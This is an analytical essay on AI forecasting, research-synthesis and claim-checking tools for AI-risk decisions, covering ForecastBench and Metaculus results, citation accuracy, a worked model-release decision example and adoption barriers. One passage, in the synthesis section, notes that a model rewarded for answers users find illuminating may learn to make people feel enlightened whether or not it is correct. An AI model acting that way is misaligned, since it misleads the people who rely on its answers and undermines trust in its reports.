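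Forecasting has an unusually clear test of success, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above them on the market questions, the first AI system to do so.

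Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had also hardly updated their answers and had worked largely alone, although forecasters do better in teams. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

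Another weakness of the market questions is that everyone who answers them sees a recent market price. One AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have done little more than copy them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price that the forecasters had seen, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons, which is needed because a few of the 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The claim that the best machines match the best people therefore still holds, but both were hardly better than the market.

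Forecasting tools that rely on market prices are less useful for AI risk, where many important questions have no market. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on its index when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Always answering "50%" scores 50, and repeating the price scores about 71. These simple models could not search the news, so a good forecaster would lose less without a price, but the scores show how much of a model's apparent skill can come from other people's forecasts.

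Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a fairer contest in which people and machines predict the same future events at the same time. According to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bots matters too.

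In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems took second and fifth place, but adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

Some earlier papers claimed superforecaster-level accuracy after testing models on events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, questions these claims because the answers may have leaked to the models, as they can in tests of claim-checkers, and telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answers doesn't work well. The live contests don't have this flaw, so the recent results are more convincing.

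### The questions that matter for AI risk

All these tests use questions that resolve quickly. The spring 2026 tournament, for example, had 297 scored questions that Metaculus expected to resolve between January and May, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds it unclear whether good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions carries over to vague, distant ones such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

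A forecasting tool will still answer questions that can't be checked for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and several web searches, it gave a probability of 7% with four sensible reasons. One was that the country doesn't count colds well enough for anyone to verify the result. Readers can judge the reasons, but no one can score the forecast until 2040, and perhaps not even then.

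Short-range accuracy may not be a good guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust, either. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so the near-term record gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Waiting wouldn't help much, because if humanity survives the century, the squared-error penalties for the two estimates will differ by less than 0.001.

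Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other weaknesses, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute:

- **Conditional questions.** An official deciding on a law needs to know what will happen if it passes and if it doesn't. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.
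- **Causes.** Countries may pass strict AI laws because they have had accidents, so accidents could be more common where laws are strict even if the laws prevent them. A correct conditional forecast would then mislead anyone who read it as the effect of the law. The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
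- **AI progress itself.** Both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year at 5%, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their misses. Some experts see this as one correlated run of bad luck, while others think that AI is a field where extrapolating from the past works badly.

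A question such as "would delaying this model reduce the chance of a catastrophe?" combines all three weaknesses with a long horizon.

Finnveden expected part of this problem. He thinks developers can learn from events for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but will have to rely on human feedback beyond that. He suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of reasoning work, then teaching those to the long-range systems. Developers could also train a model only on data from before, say, 1996 and test whether it can predict later decades. This is hard in practice because old web pages often contain later edits that give away the answer. Both ideas are promising, but there is not yet evidence from either that a machine's forecast about AI in 2040 should be trusted.

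### What synthesis tools find, and what they misreport

A good summary of research has to include the relevant studies and describe them correctly. In 2025, Lau and Golder tested whether Elicit, a commercial research assistant, could replace the searches behind four published evidence reviews. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the studies in the reviews, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. But it also found a few studies that the original searches had missed, and its results contained far less irrelevant material, which a busy official might prefer.

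Software can do much better once someone has gathered the candidate studies. In a 2025 preprint, Christian Cao and colleagues described otto-SR, a system that screens papers for medical reviews and extracts their data. It kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the reviewers. The developers tested their own system, so independent results may be less favourable. The contrast with Elicit resembles claim-checking, where search failures also cause the largest loss of accuracy.

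Research tools that search for papers can almost eliminate invented citations, but they still miscite real papers. Akari Asai and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked about recent research, while OpenScholar, their system that searches a library of papers, cited as accurately as human experts. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit of AI search engines and research agents, found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. It also found that the research agents gave highly one-sided answers to contested questions.

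These figures describe systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But the problem persisted in 2026, when AI research agents took correct numbers from the wrong experiment. None of these tests focused on AI risk, where the evidence includes company reports and blog posts as well as published papers. A tool built for medical trials would miss much of that evidence.

Some of the hardest work on AI risk requires new arguments and clearer concepts rather than summaries of existing studies. One example is an account of when an AI system would deserve moral consideration. Forethought considers this the area where AI tools could most easily go wrong, because no event or answer key shows whether a conceptual clarification is correct. People are also poor judges of such work at the time. If developers reward a model for answers that users find illuminating, it may learn to make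 people feel enlightened whether or not its answers are correct. Using another AI system as the judge doesn't remove the problem, since someone then has to make sure that the judge's small errors don't grow with each round of training.

### Which tools will arrive without help?

Much of the improvement in AI forecasters comes from general AI progress. In the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments, the choice of model affected a bot's performance more than anything else, and simple bots that used the best models reached the top five. Good supporting software was worth about nine months of model progress, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten similarly puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialised systems. A funder who pays for a better general-purpose forecaster may therefore buy a lead of six to nine months, which is useful only if it comes at the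 right moment.

Forecasting tools also have customers. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the British company Mantic has worked for the British government. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Hobbyists can compete with little money too. The Texan who won the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

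Hedge funds pay for forecasts of interest rates and oil prices, but they have less reason to pay for a test of whether an AI system can predict the effects of a safety law. A funder therefore has more reason to support the neglected parts of forecasting than the forecasters themselves. These parts include tests with conditional questions, models trained only on old data, and software that writes and resolves many questions automatically. Finnveden favoured the last two in 2024, partly because they become more useful as computing power grows.

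Much the same is true of synthesis. AI companies already sell research agents with their chatbots, and drug companies and universities have reasons to pay for faster medical reviews. Finnveden thinks automating highly structured literature reviews is too narrow an aim. He argues that even a perfect tool for combining trials of medical treatments would hardly speed up strategic work, and he would prefer help with threat modelling and policy analysis. That help would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would move synthesis towards the conceptual questions that have no clear test, so a funder would lose a good feedback signal.

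Commercial demand can produce good forecasters without making them widely available. If only hedge funds and AI companies have the best ones, they could use that advantage to become richer and more powerful, which Forethought calls epistemic power concentration. Finnveden makes a related argument for giving governments and opposition parties such tools at about the same time as the companies. So a funder could have a reason to pay for wider access to a forecaster that the market has already built.

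### A decision with numbers

Suppose an AI company's board has to decide whether to release a new model. Using invented numbers, say that delaying the release brings a loss of 10 and removes the danger, while releasing an unsafe model brings a loss of 100. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected loss from releasing it is 100p, so delay is better when p is above 10%.

Suppose the board believes the risk is 4%. A claim-checker finds that the safety report misquoted an outside evaluation, and the board raises its estimate to 6%. The report is now more accurate, but the board still releases the model, so the check doesn't reduce the expected loss. If a forecaster instead moves the estimate to 15%, the expected loss is 15 from releasing the model and 10 from delaying it. The board delays, which reduces the expected loss by 5.

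Suppose the board starts at 9%. The claim-checker finds that a safety test in the report used an older version of the model, which raises the estimate to 13%. The board delays and saves 3. A forecaster that moves the estimate from 9% to 7% would not change the board's decision, even if 7% is the better estimate.

A research-synthesis tool could change the decision without changing the probability. If the board puts the probability at 4%, and a review of earlier delays shows that they cost 3 rather than 10, the threshold for delaying falls to 3%. The board should then delay, which saves 1 in expectation.

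| What the board learns | Estimated risk | Threshold for delay | Decision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check corrects a quotation | 4% → 6% | 10% | Release | 0 |
| A forecast finds a larger danger | 4% → 15% | 10% | Delay | 5 |
| A check finds an outdated test | 9% → 13% | 10% | Delay | 3 |
| A forecast finds a smaller danger | 9% → 7% | 10% | Release | 0 |
| A synthesis finds that delay is cheap | 4% | 10% → 3% | Delay | 1 |

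The value of a tool therefore depends partly on how close the decision is. For a board already near the threshold, a simple check of a few facts may be worth more than an elaborate forecast. Tools can also prevent unnecessary delay. If a check lowers the estimate from 12% to 8%, the board releases the model with an expected loss of 8 instead of accepting the loss of 10 from delay.

These savings assume that the new estimates are right. If the forecast is 15% but the true risk is 4%, the board pays 10 to avoid an expected cost of 4 and loses 6. These forecasts are about AI, depend on what the company does and have few precedents, so they are the most likely to be wrong.

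The board also can't know in advance that the forecast will be 15%. If its 4% estimate is reasonable and the forecaster is well calibrated, the possible forecasts must average 4%. For example, there might be a one-in-five chance of a 15% forecast and a four-in-five chance of a 1.25% forecast (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 4). The forecast saves 5 in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1. A check that will return either 2% or 6% is worth nothing to this board, however accurate it is.

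### Why the tools need one another

A forecast can't be scored until someone decides what happened. For short-range forecasting, Finnveden imagines some AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others answering them, and others reading the paper and recording the outcomes. The last group would be checking claims, and if they made mistakes, the forecasters would learn from false results.

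The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the checker records the wrong outcome for a share e of yes-or-no questions. For an event with a true probability p, the forecast that scores best on average is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If events of some kind happen 95% of the time and the checker gets 10% of outcomes wrong, it will record them as happening 0.855 + 0.005 = 86% of the time. A forecaster trained on these results would learn to say 86%. Its score would look good to its developers, since the same faulty checker would do the scoring. More data wouldn't fix this, but more accurate checks would.

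Forecasters also need facts before they start. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in a survey of bot builders after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 winners said they rigorously calculated how often similar events had happened, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Counting past events is a job for research synthesis. Preseen is also trying to score news pundits on their records to help its system determine which ones are reliable, similar to the reliability tracker that Forethought proposed for the public.

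Syntheses need claim-checkers to verify their citations, which is easier than other claim-checking because it needs no search. Suppose a review has 60 citations, of which 80% are accurate. A checker that judges 90% of both good and bad citations correctly would catch about 11 of the 12 bad ones and wrongly flag about five of the 48 good ones. At the 1.3 cents per claim that Ullrich and Drchal paid, checking all 60 would cost about 78 cents, and a person would then have to read only the 16 flagged citations.

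However, a combination can't be more reliable than its sources. If one language model writes the review, checks its citations and makes the forecast, a single misunderstanding could pass through all three steps.

### The case for claim-checking

Claim-checkers have advantages that the toy decision leaves out. They are quick to use, because someone who doubts a sentence already has everything the tool needs. A forecaster needs a precise question with a date and a definition, which is hard to write. A person can also verify a check by reading the passage it cites, often within a minute, but can't verify a forecast of a 15% risk of catastrophe that way.

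Claim-checkers are also useful to people who don't make the final decision. A journalist or a junior official can use one to find an error in a company's safety report and ask about it. A forecast from the same person would carry less weight, because the company could dismiss it as an opinion.

The argument about money may be stronger still. Investors can trade on a better forecast than others have, so forecasting companies can charge for accuracy. An accurate check of an AI company's statement about its safeguards benefits everyone who reads it, but hardly anyone can profit from it. The company has little reason to pay for the check, and readers would be suspicious if a competitor did. Publishers will pay for software that finds fake references, and AI companies will pay to reduce errors in their chatbots' answers, but few customers will pay for a public record of whether powerful people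 told the truth.

Claim-checking may be less relevant to AI risk than forecasting and still be the better use of a donor's money. Suppose a perfect forecaster would do ten times as much good as a perfect claim-checker for each month it arrives early. If a donation could bring the forecaster forward by one month or the claim-checker by 12 months, funding the claim-checker would do slightly more good, by a ratio of 12 to 10. These figures are guesses, and a reasonable person could reverse the result by assuming that forecasting is twenty times as valuable.

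### Is distribution the real obstacle?

Some developers object that this overlooks the main difficulty, which is getting tools to people. Developers have repeatedly built browser extensions that can place notes beside any web page. One of them, Hypothesis, has existed for over a decade, and most internet users have never seen a note written with it. Ad blockers are a rare exception, used by perhaps three in ten internet users, but they save their users time on almost every page, while a fact-checking extension mostly tells people things they didn't ask about. The objection fits the history of professional fact-checks, which lost much of their audience when Google and Meta stopped showing them.

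Good forecasts haven't won over institutions either. Human superforecasters have been available for years, but few organisations use them routinely. Finnveden guesses that forecasting was useful but not useful enough to let outsiders beat experienced professionals, and that professions are slow to change their habits. He expects AI forecasters to be adopted more easily, partly because people are used to measuring AI systems with numbers. Lower prices may also help, since a human forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes.

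Cheap and accurate probabilities may still not be what decision-makers want. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future whose author works with Preseen, suggests that the main challenge may be working out how to use forecasts. An official can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would change it. AI systems can answer those follow-up questions, while human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive to do so.

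The objection is weaker for AI risk than for public misinformation because a few hundred people make many of the important decisions, and a tool for them doesn't need millions of users or a platform's permission. Finnveden suggests developing such tools in close contact with AI companies, or inside them, where the teams could also use unreleased models. He expects more friction with governments and would start elsewhere. Working closely with companies suits forecasting and synthesis, which help a company with its own plans, better than claim-checking, because some of the claims that most need checking are the company's own.

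For the general public, chatbots are more promising than browser extensions. People already ask them whether things are true, and a company that built claim-checking into its chatbot would reach its users without asking them to install anything. Synthesis tools spread this way. The drawback is that the company would control the checker, even when it checks the company's own statements.
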